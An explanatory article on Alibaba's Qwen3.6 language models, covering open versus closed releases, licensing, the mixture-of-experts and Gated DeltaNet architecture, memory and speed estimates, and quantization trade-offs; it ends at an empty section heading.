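# Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models: a closed flagship and two open-weight models

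## Which models make up Qwen3.6, and which of them are open?

Qwen3.6 is a generation of large language models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team developed it as the successor to Qwen3.5, released that February. It has four main models. Anyone may download two of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B, and run them on their own machines. Alibaba offers the other two, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, only as a service hosted on its own servers.

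By its own count, Alibaba Cloud had already released more than 400 Qwen models for download since 2023, and users had downloaded them over a billion times and built more than 200,000 modified versions. But Alibaba did not offer Max-Preview, which it billed as the strongest Qwen3.6 model, for download.

### Weights, tokens and windows

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which software licences count as open source, similarly defines weights in *The Open Source AI Definition* as learned parameters that are laid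 over an architecture (the plan of the calculation) to produce an output from an input. The "27B" in Qwen3.6-27B stands for 27 billion parameters.

An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, so anyone who has them can run the model without further help from its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send in text and get text back.

The models process text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Alibaba Cloud's *Models* (2026), a guide to its hosted models, equates a million tokens with roughly 750,000 English words, or eight to ten novels. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including instructions, documents, the earlier part of a conversation and the answer. Plus has a window of 1,000,000 tokens but accepts at most 991,808 of them as input, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-plus*.

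People can try the models on Qwen Studio, a chat site. Programs can use them through an API, which accepts a request naming the model and returns the model's reply, usually for a charge per token. Alibaba offers its API on its Model Studio platform, called Bailian in China.

Alibaba aimed the whole generation at agentic coding. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model breaks a complex programming task into parts, writes and tests code, and troubleshoots in repeated rounds. To fix a bug, for example, the model opens the relevant files, runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits the code and runs the tests again. Each round adds text to the model's context window, which is one reason programmers care about the window's length.

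### Four releases in three weeks

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April 2026. Alibaba Cloud's press release that day, *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), also promised the open-source community "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". Its more technical announcement, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, said the company would release "smaller-scale variants" within days. So before any of the open models appeared, Alibaba had already said they would be the smaller ones.

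The two open models followed on 16 April (35B-A3B) and 22 April (27B), according to Qwen's project page on GitHub, a site where developers publish code (Qwen, 2026). Alibaba released Max-Preview between them, on 20 April. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* describes it as an early look at the company's "next proprietary model", still under development, and claims it achieved the top score on six coding benchmarks.

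| Model | Released (2026) | Access | Licence | Disclosed size | Inputs | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Closed: Alibaba's service only | Proprietary | None | Text, images, video | 1,000,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 April | Open weights; Alibaba also hosts it as Qwen3.6-Flash | Apache 2.0 | 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active | Text, images, video | 262,144 (1,000,000 as Flash) |
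| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April | Closed: Alibaba's service only | Proprietary | None | Text | 256k |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 April | Open weights | Apache 2.0 | 27 billion parameters, all active | Text, images, video | 262,144 |

Max-Preview accepts only text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 Max Preview*, while both open-weight models also accept images and video. Its context window is about a quarter as long as Plus's. Plus is therefore the better choice for a customer who wants to submit a screenshot or load a very large body of code at once, and Alibaba's guide recommends it for large codebases.

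"256k" and "262k" usually refer to the same context window, because computer engineers often count in units of 1,024, and 256 times 1,024 is 262,144. The downloadable models can also go beyond their native length. AI/ML API's *Qwen3.6-27B*, a reseller's page, lists an extended window of 1,010,000 tokens for the 27B model. NVIDIA's data sheet *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026) gives nearly the same figure for the other open model, using YaRN, a technique for extending the window.

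### What Apache 2.0 permits, and what Alibaba withholds

The right to use published weights comes from their licence. Qwen says it releases all its open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a licence long used for ordinary software. Under Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0*, the licensor grants every recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence to reproduce the work, make derivative works from it, sublicense it and distribute it. A company may therefore build Qwen3.6-27B into a product it sells, or train the model further on its own documents and sell the altered version, without asking or paying Alibaba. Because the licence is irrevocable, Alibaba could take down its download page but could not withdraw the rights in copies that people already have.

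The conditions are light and mostly apply to redistribution. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They do not have to publish their changes. The licence also grants patent rights, which a user loses by suing over patents in the work.

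Alibaba later offered the weights of a bigger model under a custom licence rather than Apache 2.0, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The terms can also depend on the supplier. NVIDIA distributes 35B-A3B in a ready-made package for its own hardware under its own software and model agreements, and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information. A user who wants only the Apache terms can download the weights from Qwen's pages on Hugging Face or ModelScope.

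Alibaba calls both downloadable models "fully open-source", but they do not meet the strictest widely known standard, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. In its short version, the definition requires makers to offer the system freely with all the necessary code, data and parameters. According to BigDATAwire (2024), developers need not hand over the training data itself, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also publish the code they used to filter the data and train the model.

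Qwen3.6 falls well short of that. In its sheet for 35B-A3B, NVIDIA lists the amount of text, image and video data as "Undisclosed", along with how the developers collected and labelled it. Qwen's project page explains how to run the models and recommends tools for training them further, but it does not supply the code or data that produced them. The weights are enough for a programmer who wants to run or adapt a coding assistant on a private server. But without the code and data, nobody outside Alibaba can rebuild the models from scratch, and researchers cannot check whether a particular book or test question was in the training data. "Open-weight" is the accurate term, and Qwen's own page uses it when describing the licence.

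Alibaba's announcements can also mislead about which models are open. At the end, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* includes Plus and Max-Preview in the "Qwen3.6 open-source family" as "API-accessible" members. Closed models are normally available through an API, and Artificial Analysis lists the weights of both Plus and Max-Preview as unavailable.

### Flash is the hosted form of an open model

Qwen3.6-Flash, which Model Studio also offers, is the commercial name for 35B-A3B, not a fifth model. In its announcement of the open model, Alibaba Cloud tells developers that they can download the weights or call the same model through the API as "qwen3.6-flash", and its news summary for that week also says the two are the same. The dates match too, since Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-flash* dates the first fixed version of the hosted model to 16 April, the day the weights came out.

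Flash, the hosted version, has a context window of 1,000,000 tokens, compared with 262,144 by default for the downloadable weights, and Alibaba adds services such as web search. The longer window doesn't necessarily mean the weights are different, because users can extend the downloaded model's window to about the same length with YaRN.

A model can be both open and hosted. Alibaba gives away the weights behind Flash and charges for running them, and the licence lets its competitors do the same. Microsoft does so on its Azure cloud, where the catalogue entry, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, lists text as the only input. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 Plus* lists only one provider for Plus, Alibaba. A customer unhappy with the price or reliability of Flash can therefore use the same weights elsewhere, while a Plus customer would have to change models.

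Alibaba also said an API for the 27B model was "coming soon". Two days after the model's release, Alibaba's guide still listed only Max-Preview, Plus and Flash as hosted Qwen3.6 models.

### Mistakes about size and date

Alibaba has not disclosed parameter counts for Plus or Max-Preview. Several pages give one for Max-Preview anyway, and their numbers differ widely. Van Weelie's marketing blog post *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) gives it 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, and praises its low running costs. Those figures belong to 35B-A3B, which was released four days before Max-Preview. News stories often covered the two models together, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) did, and a hasty reader could easily have attributed one model's specifications to the other.

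OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, makes the opposite error in its entry *Qwen3.6 Max Preview* (2026), which puts the total at about a trillion parameters. That figure probably comes from an older model, Qwen3-Max, which did have a trillion parameters, as *Alibaba Expands Qwen3 Family With 1 Trillion-Parameter Max, Open-Weights Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni* reported in 2025. Max-Preview may well be a similar size, but that is a guess. There is no published figure to support any argument about how efficient Max-Preview is or what it costs Alibaba to run.

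Some sources also give wrong release dates. Qwen's own page dates the release of 35B-A3B to 16 April. Some pages give 2 April, which is the date of Plus and cannot be right, because on that day Alibaba was still promising to release the open models later. CnTechPost is a day off, since it places the release three days before that of Max-Preview, which would be 17 April. OpenRouter lists Max-Preview under 27 April, which is probably the day the model reached that service, a week after Alibaba announced it.

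### Three ways to deploy Qwen3.6

The choice among these models depends mainly on where the model will run and what it has to do. A customer who wants the most capable Qwen3.6 model rents Max-Preview from Alibaba. In its guide, Alibaba recommends the model for the hardest reasoning and warns that it costs more. The customer needs no special hardware, but every prompt goes to Alibaba's servers, and Alibaba decides how long the model stays available.

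Developers who want to keep their code in-house can use the 27B model. It is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token, and Alibaba Cloud recommends it as the simpler design to deploy. The 35B-A3B model suits developers who care more about speed. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. It therefore does roughly a ninth of the 27B model's arithmetic per token, but it still needs enough memory to hold all 35 billion.

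## How do the two open models work, and why are there two?

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B share most of their design. Both generate text one token at a time and combine the same two kinds of attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text. They differ mainly in what each layer does after attention. The 27B model puts every token through one large network, while 35B-A3B puts each token through a few small networks selected from a large set.

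### One token through 35B-A3B

Suppose the word "return" in a line of code is one token. The model looks it up in a table of 248,320 rows and retrieves a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers. These dimensions come from Qwen's model card for 35B-A3B, the specification sheet published with the weights.

The vector then passes through 40 layers, each with two stages. In the attention stage, the model brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "return" reflects the function it belongs to. In the feed-forward stage, the model processes that token's vector alone. Each stage adds its result to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Then it repeats the process with the token it just wrote.

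In 35B-A3B, the feed-forward stage is a mixture of experts. *Millie 2* (2026), a paper about running a later Qwen model on phones, defines an expert as a gated feed-forward network that projects a token's vector to an intermediate form and back. Each layer has 256 experts to select from and one shared expert that processes every token. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, an independent diagram of the model, shows how the selection works:

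1. The router, a small matrix, turns the token's 2,048 numbers into 256 scores, one for each expert.
2. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. The router keeps the eight largest shares and rescales them so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The eight experts process the vector, and the model adds their outputs in proportion to their shares.
5. The shared expert processes the vector too, and a gate of its own scales its output before the model adds it to the rest.

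The other 248 experts in this layer do nothing for this token. Each of the 40 layers has its own router and experts, so the model makes 40 selections per token. The design doesn't assign the experts subjects such as law or Python, despite their name. The router learns which experts to choose during training, along with the rest of the model.

The idle experts are still useful. The design goes back to an earlier experimental model with 512 experts per layer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement reports that adding experts steadily reduced the model's prediction errors in training, even when the number used per token stayed the same. More experts therefore give a model more capacity with almost no extra arithmetic.

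The experts hold about 32 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters, by a rough tally from the model card. Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 512 numbers, or about 3.1 million parameters, and each of the 40 layers has 257 experts. A single token uses only nine experts per layer, or about 1.1 billion parameters in total. Attention and the vocabulary tables account for most of the other 2 billion parameters active for each token.

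### One token through the dense 27B model

The 27B model has no router because each layer has only one feed-forward network. According to Qwen's model card, the model has 64 layers and its vectors are 5,120 numbers wide. Each network widens the vector to 17,408 numbers and narrows it again. By the same tally, these networks hold about 17 billion of the model's 27 billion parameters, and every token goes through all of them.

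| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 | 64 |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 30 | 48 |
| Full-attention layers | 10 | 16 |
| Numbers in a token's vector | 2,048 | 5,120 |
| Feed-forward stage | 8 of 256 experts, plus 1 shared | One network |
| Inner width of the feed-forward stage | 512 per expert | 17,408 |
| Parameters used per token | About 3 billion | About 27 billion |
| Operations per token, short context | About 6 billion | About 54 billion |

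### Full attention and Gated DeltaNet

In full attention, the model computes three smaller vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. This lets the model retrieve an exact detail, such as a variable name, from far back in the text.

The drawback is that longer texts need more memory and computation. The software keeps all the earlier keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, which grows with every token. Each token also needs more comparisons than the one before, so the 100,000th needs about ten times as many as the 10,000th. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

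A Gated DeltaNet layer stores information about earlier tokens in a set of fixed-size matrices, called its state, rather than keeping a list of those tokens. It updates the state as each token arrives, so processing the 100,000th token takes no more computation than processing the tenth.

Both Qwen3.6 models stack their layers in groups of four, three with Gated DeltaNet and then one with full attention. Only the full-attention layers have a cache that grows with the text. In the 27B model, those 16 layers store 32,768 numbers per token, a quarter of what the model would store if all 64 layers used full attention. The DeltaNet states add about 38 million numbers regardless of the text's length, equal to the cache for roughly 1,150 tokens. For long texts, the mix saves nearly three quarters of this memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training models further, gives the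 same proportion for Qwen3.5, which has the same mix.

### The update rule of Gated DeltaNet

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the method with this rule for updating the state:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

- $S_{t-1}$ and $S_t$ are the state before and after token number $t$. In Qwen3.6 each is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. A DeltaNet layer has 48 such matrices in the 27B model and 32 in 35B-A3B.
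- $k_t$ is the token's key, a column of 128 numbers that acts as a label. The model scales it to length 1.
- $v_t$ is the token's value, the 128 numbers to store under that label.
- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the decay. It sets how much of the old state survives.
- $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, is the writing strength.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and $\top$ turns a column into a row, so that $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix linking the value to its key.

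The model computes the key, the value, the decay and the writing strength from the current token's vector. To read from the state, it multiplies the state by the token's query, $q_t$, and gets $S_t q_t$.

The rule is easier to follow in a rearranged form, close to the one in Qwen's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report on a later model:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t\right)k_t^\top$$

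The layer first shrinks the old state by the decay. It then looks up the value the shrunken state already holds under the new key, $\alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t$, and subtracts it from the new value to get the error. It writes only this error to the state, scaled by the writing strength.

Suppose a program sets a variable to 5 and later to 7, with the key standing for the variable's name and the value for its number, though real keys and values rarely have such a tidy meaning. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the lookup returns 5 when the 7 arrives, the error is 2, and the updated state returns 7. If $\beta$ is one half instead, the updated state returns 6. Older forms of linear attention, the family to which DeltaNet belongs, add each new value to the old ones and would return 12. When the text changes subject, a decay $\alpha$ near 0 clears the whole state at once.

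A state of fixed size can't hold everything, however. A 128-number key allows at most 128 completely distinct labels, and beyond that the stored values start to interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues tested this by having small models of 1.3 billion parameters find a number hidden in a long run of essays. Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2% on texts of 4,000 tokens and 29.6% on texts of 8,000, though part of that drop is probably because it was trained on texts of only 4,000 tokens. It also trailed a standard attention model in retrieval from real documents of up to 2,000 tokens, averaging 30.6% against 37.0%. A hybrid of DeltaNet and attention over a limited window averaged 39.0%.

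### Why three to one?

According to Alibaba Cloud, linear attention alone was fast but weak at recall, standard attention alone was computationally demanding, and a three-to-one mix beat both in its experiments. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, published in August 2026, gave detailed figures for three versions of a model that Qwen trained on the Qwen3.5 architecture, with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 over nine benchmarks. The version that limited attention to a 128-token window in three of every four layers averaged 51.2, and the version that used DeltaNet in those layers averaged 53.8. The DeltaNet version beat the full-attention version on eight of the nine benchmarks and lost by 1.3 points on EvalPlus, a coding test.

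So the more efficient design also did better, at least at that scale. But the nine benchmarks are mostly short questions, which barely test recall over a long document, and all three versions had far less training than a finished model. The comparison also didn't test other ratios. *What Broke & Why* reports that one-to-one wastes cache, that seven-to-one loses recall, and that three teams independently settled on three-to-one. Alibaba kept the design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an announcement from LMSYS, which develops the model-serving software SGLang.

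### Why the larger file takes less arithmetic

For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. That comes to roughly 54 billion operations per token for the 27B model and 6 billion for 35B-A3B, which accounts for the ninefold difference mentioned earlier.

The file is larger, though, because the router may send the next token to any expert and all of them must be available. Each model's speed also depends on how quickly the computer can read weights from memory.

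The rule of two operations per active parameter leaves out the comparisons in the full-attention layers, which add more operations as the text grows. Based on the dimensions on the model cards, each earlier token adds about 390,000 operations to the processing of a new token in the 27B model, and about 160,000 in 35B-A3B. After 10,000 tokens, this adds about 4 billion and 1.6 billion operations, still fewer than the parameters require. At the end of a full 262,144-token window, it adds about 103 billion and 43 billion, for totals of roughly 157 billion and 49 billion. The 27B model then needs about three times as many operations per token as 35B-A3B, down from nine times.

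The DeltaNet layers save computation. By the same calculation, if all 64 layers of the 27B model used full attention, a token at the end of the window would need over 400 billion operations for attention alone.

Alibaba Cloud advertised a much larger gain for Qwen3-Next, with more than ten times the throughput of the older Qwen3-32B on contexts beyond 32,000 tokens. But that figure reflects both the new attention and a tenth as many active parameters, because Qwen3-Next is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen3-32B is dense.

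### Guessing several tokens ahead

A model normally needs a full pass through its layers for every token it writes. Both open Qwen3.6 models have an extra module for multi-token prediction, which guesses several of the next tokens with little computation. The main model then checks the guesses together in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake and discarding the rest. This technique, called speculative decoding, can save time because the computer fetches a set of weights once and uses it for several tokens, and fetching is often the slow part. It doesn't reduce the main model's arithmetic.

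The model cards recommend speculative decoding settings that guess two or three tokens ahead, but give no success rate. For the later Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that four-step guessing yielded an average of about four tokens per check. However, *What Broke & Why* warns that speculative decoding "falls flat" with Qwen3.5's hybrid attention.

Both may be right, because a high rate of correct guesses doesn't guarantee a large speedup. After a wrong guess, software can delete the unwanted entries from a KV cache. But a DeltaNet state has already blended in the wrong token, so the software must restore an earlier copy. In 35B-A3B, tokens checked together will also tend to need different experts, which means fetching more weights. Users should measure the gain on their own machines before relying on it.

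### Images and video

Both models include a vision encoder, a network that converts an image into vectors of the same width as the model's text vectors. The model's layers process both kinds of vector together, so a programmer can ask about a screenshot and an error message in the same request.

Video takes up a lot of context. By default the software samples two frames per second. For long videos, Qwen suggests a setting that allows up to 224,000 video tokens, or about 85% of the standard window. People who need only text can leave the encoder out when they start the model with vLLM, a popular program for running models, and use the freed memory for a longer cache.

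### Thinking and non-thinking modes

By default, both models write out reasoning before the answer, between markers that let software hide it or display it separately. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, reasoning first makes models more accurate on tasks such as logic and computation but slower to respond. Developers can turn it off for a request by setting `enable_thinking` to false, and both modes use the same weights. Users of the older Qwen3 models could also switch modes by typing a command in the message, but Qwen3.6 doesn't officially support that.

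Each token of reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the answer. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most queries and 81,920 for competition-level math and programming problems. A reply that used all 32,768 tokens would take about 1,800 trillion operations on the 27B model and 200 trillion on 35B-A3B, not counting the attention comparisons.

### Keeping earlier reasoning with preserve_thinking

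When the user sends a new message, the software normally drops the reasoning behind earlier replies and keeps only the replies. Reasoning about the current request stays, however many files the model opens or commands it runs. A coding agent that works for an hour on one instruction therefore keeps all its reasoning from that hour until the programmer writes back, for example to ask why a test still fails.

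The `preserve_thinking` option keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns in the conversation. Qwen trained the Qwen3.6 models to use it, and Alibaba Cloud recommends it for agentic tasks. The closed Max-Preview supports it too.

Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns uses up context. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning in each turn, the conversation carries 45,000 tokens of old reasoning by the tenth turn, about 17% of the standard window. The full-attention layers have to search through those tokens every time the model writes a new one.

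The option may save work in two ways: the model doesn't have to work out again why it rejected a solution, and the software can reuse more of its cache. Tencent Cloud, another Chinese cloud company, explains in *Preserved Thinking*, its documentation of a similar feature, that keeping old reasoning leaves the beginning of the conversation unchanged, so more of each request matches text the system has already processed. If the software removes old reasoning, the text after that point no longer matches, and the model has to process it again.

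Qwen says the feature reduces total token use "in many cases" but gives no measurements. Savings are most likely in a long debugging session, where each request builds on the last. Someone who asks a series of unrelated questions would fill the context window for little benefit.

### Alibaba's case for each model

Alibaba Cloud calls the 27B model simpler to deploy because it avoids "MoE routing complexity", and says users had requested this size most. If a company spreads an MoE model's experts over several chips, a popular expert can overload one chip while others sit idle. Anyone who trains an MoE model further must also keep the router from sending too many tokens to the same few experts.

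But the dense 27B model avoids only part of the difficulty. In the Qwen3-Next announcement, Alibaba Cloud said that combining hybrid attention with sparse experts had caused stability and efficiency problems in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that it had solved them. The 27B model has the same hybrid attention. *What Broke & Why* describes a Qwen3.5 training run that crashed in the specialised code for DeltaNet, which both open Qwen3.6 models also need.

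The case for 35B-A3B is its efficiency. Alibaba Cloud says that with only 3 billion active parameters, it rivals much larger dense models, including Qwen3.5-27B. The newer 27B model, however, scores higher than 35B-A3B on all ten coding benchmarks for which Qwen lists both.

That result explains why it makes sense to offer both. Their files are fairly close in size, so many machines that can hold one can hold the other. A developer who wants the best answers and can wait for them has reason to choose 27B. 35B-A3B is a better fit for someone who serves many users, or whose computer has plenty of memory but a modest processor.

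### What is unknown about the training

According to the model cards, both models went through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and then post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Qwen has not released the training data, and the cards omit how much computing the training took and which coding tasks it included.

It is also unclear how much of Qwen3.6 is new. A user on Hugging Face noticed that 35B-A3B has the same architecture as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and asked whether it was the older model with new post-training. The two-month gap between the generations makes that plausible, but Qwen could also have trained a new model from scratch on the same design. Since the weights of both generations are public, researchers could compare them. A close match would be strong evidence that Qwen started from the older model, though it would not show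 what Qwen trained the model on afterwards.

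## What does it take to run the open models oneself?

Running the open models mainly requires memory. A computer must keep all of a model's weights and the attention cache in memory, and the speed at which it reads them largely determines how fast the model generates text. With 4-bit weights, either open Qwen3.6 model can run on a single high-end graphics card or a well-equipped laptop.

### Memory for the weights

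A model's size is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used for each one. Qwen publishes the weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 27B model needs about 54 GB and 35B-A3B about 70 GB. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits the figures halve, and at 4 bits they halve again.

| Memory needed | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 54 GB | 70 GB |
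| Weights at 8 bits | 27 GB | 35 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Attention cache, 32,000 tokens | 2.1 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Attention cache, 262,144 tokens | 17.2 GB | 5.4 GB |

The published files are close to these estimates. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, gives the size of the full 27B download as 55.6 GB. It is slightly larger than estimated because "27B" is rounded. *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF*, a page from Unsloth, a company that makes quantized versions of models, lists 27.8 billion parameters, which take up 55.6 GB at two bytes each.

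The 4-bit version that Willison downloaded is 16.8 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter. To quantize a model, software divides the weights into small groups, chooses a scale for each group, and rounds every weight to a whole multiple of its group's scale. Four bits allow 16 multiples. If the scale is 0.1, the software stores a weight of 0.23 as 2, and the model later uses 0.2. The average is above 4 bits because the scales take up space and this file format keeps some of the more sensitive matrices at higher precision. At the same average, 35B-A3B would take about 22 GB.

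### Memory for the attention cache

According to its model card, each of the 27B model's 16 full-attention layers caches four keys and four values per token, each 256 numbers long. At two bytes per number, one token takes

$$16 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 \times 2 = 65{,}536 \text{ bytes.}$$

The first 2 in the formula is for the key and the value, and the second is the number of bytes used to store each number. Multiplying the result by the number of tokens gives 2.1 GB at 32,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at the full 262,144. The 35B-A3B model has ten full-attention layers with two sets of keys and values each, so a token takes only 20,480 bytes. The Gated DeltaNet layers add well under 1 GB to either model, regardless of text length.

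With a full window, the 27B model's cache is larger than its 4-bit weights. Qwen suggests a shorter window for users who run out of memory, but advises keeping at least 128K tokens because the model relies on long contexts for complex tasks. A cache of that length takes 8.6 GB, which brings the total with the 16.8 GB model file to 25.4 GB. That is too much for a 24 GB graphics card once the software's own memory use is included.

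Users can also quantize the cache, and storing it at 8 bits would cut the total to about 21 GB. *UltraQuant* (2026) goes down to 4 bits, and its experiments include Qwen3.6-27B with a 128K context on two of AMD's MI355X data-centre cards. In its tests of long conversations, the server slowed down once an 8-bit cache no longer fitted in memory, while the 4-bit cache still fitted and responses stayed fast.

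### Why memory speed limits writing speed

To write one token, the computer must read every active weight from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second and performs 100 trillion operations per second needs 54 milliseconds to read the weights of the 16-bit 27B model and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) likewise describes writing tokens as often limited by memory speed when a server handles few requests at once.

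Dividing the memory speed by the gigabytes read per token therefore gives an upper limit on the number of tokens per second. At 1,000 GB per second, the limits are:

| Upper limit, tokens per second | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 18 | 167 |
| 8-bit weights | 37 | 333 |
| 4-bit weights | 74 | 667 |
| 4-bit weights and a full 262,144-token cache | 33 | 146 |

The figures in the last row are lower because the computer must also read the cache for every new token. A long context slows 35B-A3B relatively more because the computer reads so few of its weights for each token.

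Real speeds fall short of these limits, especially for mixture-of-experts models. *What Broke & Why* lists measurements for two older Qwen models at 8 bits on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre card. The dense Qwen3-32B generated about 46 tokens per second, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, generated about 155. The rule predicts that the second model would be roughly ten times as fast, but it was 3.4 times as fast. Each token also requires some fixed work, such as selecting experts and starting many small calculations, which takes a larger share of the time when there is little data to read. 35B-A3B should therefore be a few times faster than the 27B model, not nine or ten times.

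Multi-token prediction can raise these limits, and Unsloth advertises a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for the 27B model with no loss of accuracy.

When reading a prompt, by contrast, the computer processes many tokens together and uses each weight many times after fetching it, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A 100,000-token prompt takes about 5,400 trillion operations on the 27B model and 600 trillion on 35B-A3B, not counting attention. A laptop that sustained 50 trillion operations per second would need nearly two minutes for the 27B model and 12 seconds for 35B-A3B. People who load large codebases will notice this wait more than the writing speed.

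### Willison's test of the 4-bit 27B model

Willison tried the 27B model on the day it came out. He ran the 16.8 GB file in llama-server, part of the free program llama.cpp, with a context window of 65,536 tokens and one request at a time. Reasoning and `preserve_thinking` were on, and the vision encoder was off. Willison wrote on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, that his computer was an M5 Pro with 128 GB of memory and that the model needed only about 20 GB of it. That fits the calculation above, which gives 16.8 GB for the weights and 4.3 GB for a full cache.

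Willison asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, written as SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. The model wrote 4,444 tokens in 2 minutes 53 seconds, or 25.57 tokens per second. The bicycle had spokes, a chain and a correctly shaped frame, but its handlebars were slightly detached. The pelican had a good bill and oddly bent legs that reached the pedals. He called the result outstanding for a local model of this size. A second drawing, of an opossum on an electric scooter, took 6,575 tokens at 24.74 tokens per second.

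At that speed the computer was reading about 430 GB of weights per second. The test shows that the model runs at a usable pace on a personal computer, but a drawing from a 20-token prompt is weak evidence of how it would perform in agentic coding, where it has to keep track of many files. More reasoning also means longer waits, and an answer that used all 32,768 tokens Qwen recommends allowing would take about 21 minutes.

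Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, reported using the 27B model almost daily for a month and a half on an Apple M2 Ultra or an RTX 5090 graphics card, in a comment that Willison quoted in June 2026. He considered it very capable for coding but used it for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining software, with a short prompt and a stripped-down coding agent.

### What quantization costs in accuracy

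At 8 bits, the loss in quality is usually too small to measure. Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight model versions from 11 families, including Qwen, on seven benchmarks. The developers' own 8-bit versions used about a quarter less energy than the 16-bit ones, with no measurable change in the overall score.

Four-bit versions also seem safe for many tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three sizes of Qwen3.5 working as agents. The 4-bit versions scored between 1.3 points lower and 8 points higher, and all the differences could be due to chance. The 9B model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits, and the 4-bit version needed only about 6.5 GB. But the benchmark was too small to detect a modest loss, and its data-processing tasks may not test every ability that quantization could damage.

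In tests of Qwen3 and Phi-4, a Microsoft model family, *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that quantization lowered scores more on reasoning benchmarks than on general ones, and the gap was wider at 3 bits than at 4. Quantized models can also write longer reasoning even when they reach the right answer, and the extra tokens offset some of the speed gained from a smaller file.

Below 3 bits, results can fall sharply. *NariQ* (2026), which presents a method for such extreme compression, reports these scores for one model:

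| Bits per weight | AIME (competition math) | RealWorldQA (images) | MGSM (math in several languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.7% | 82.4% | 94.0% |
| 3.0 | 98.3% | 82.4% | 93.1% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.3% | 91.8% |
| 2.0 | 86.0% | 80.9% | 90.6% |

Ordinary quantization methods would probably do worse at these sizes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 4-bit coding agents based on Qwen2.5-Coder and Devstral, argues that even when an agent's final score stays stable, quantization can change how it uses its tools, revises its code and fails. Anyone planning to let a 4-bit Qwen3.6 model edit code unattended should test it on their own repository first.

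### Which model suits which machine?

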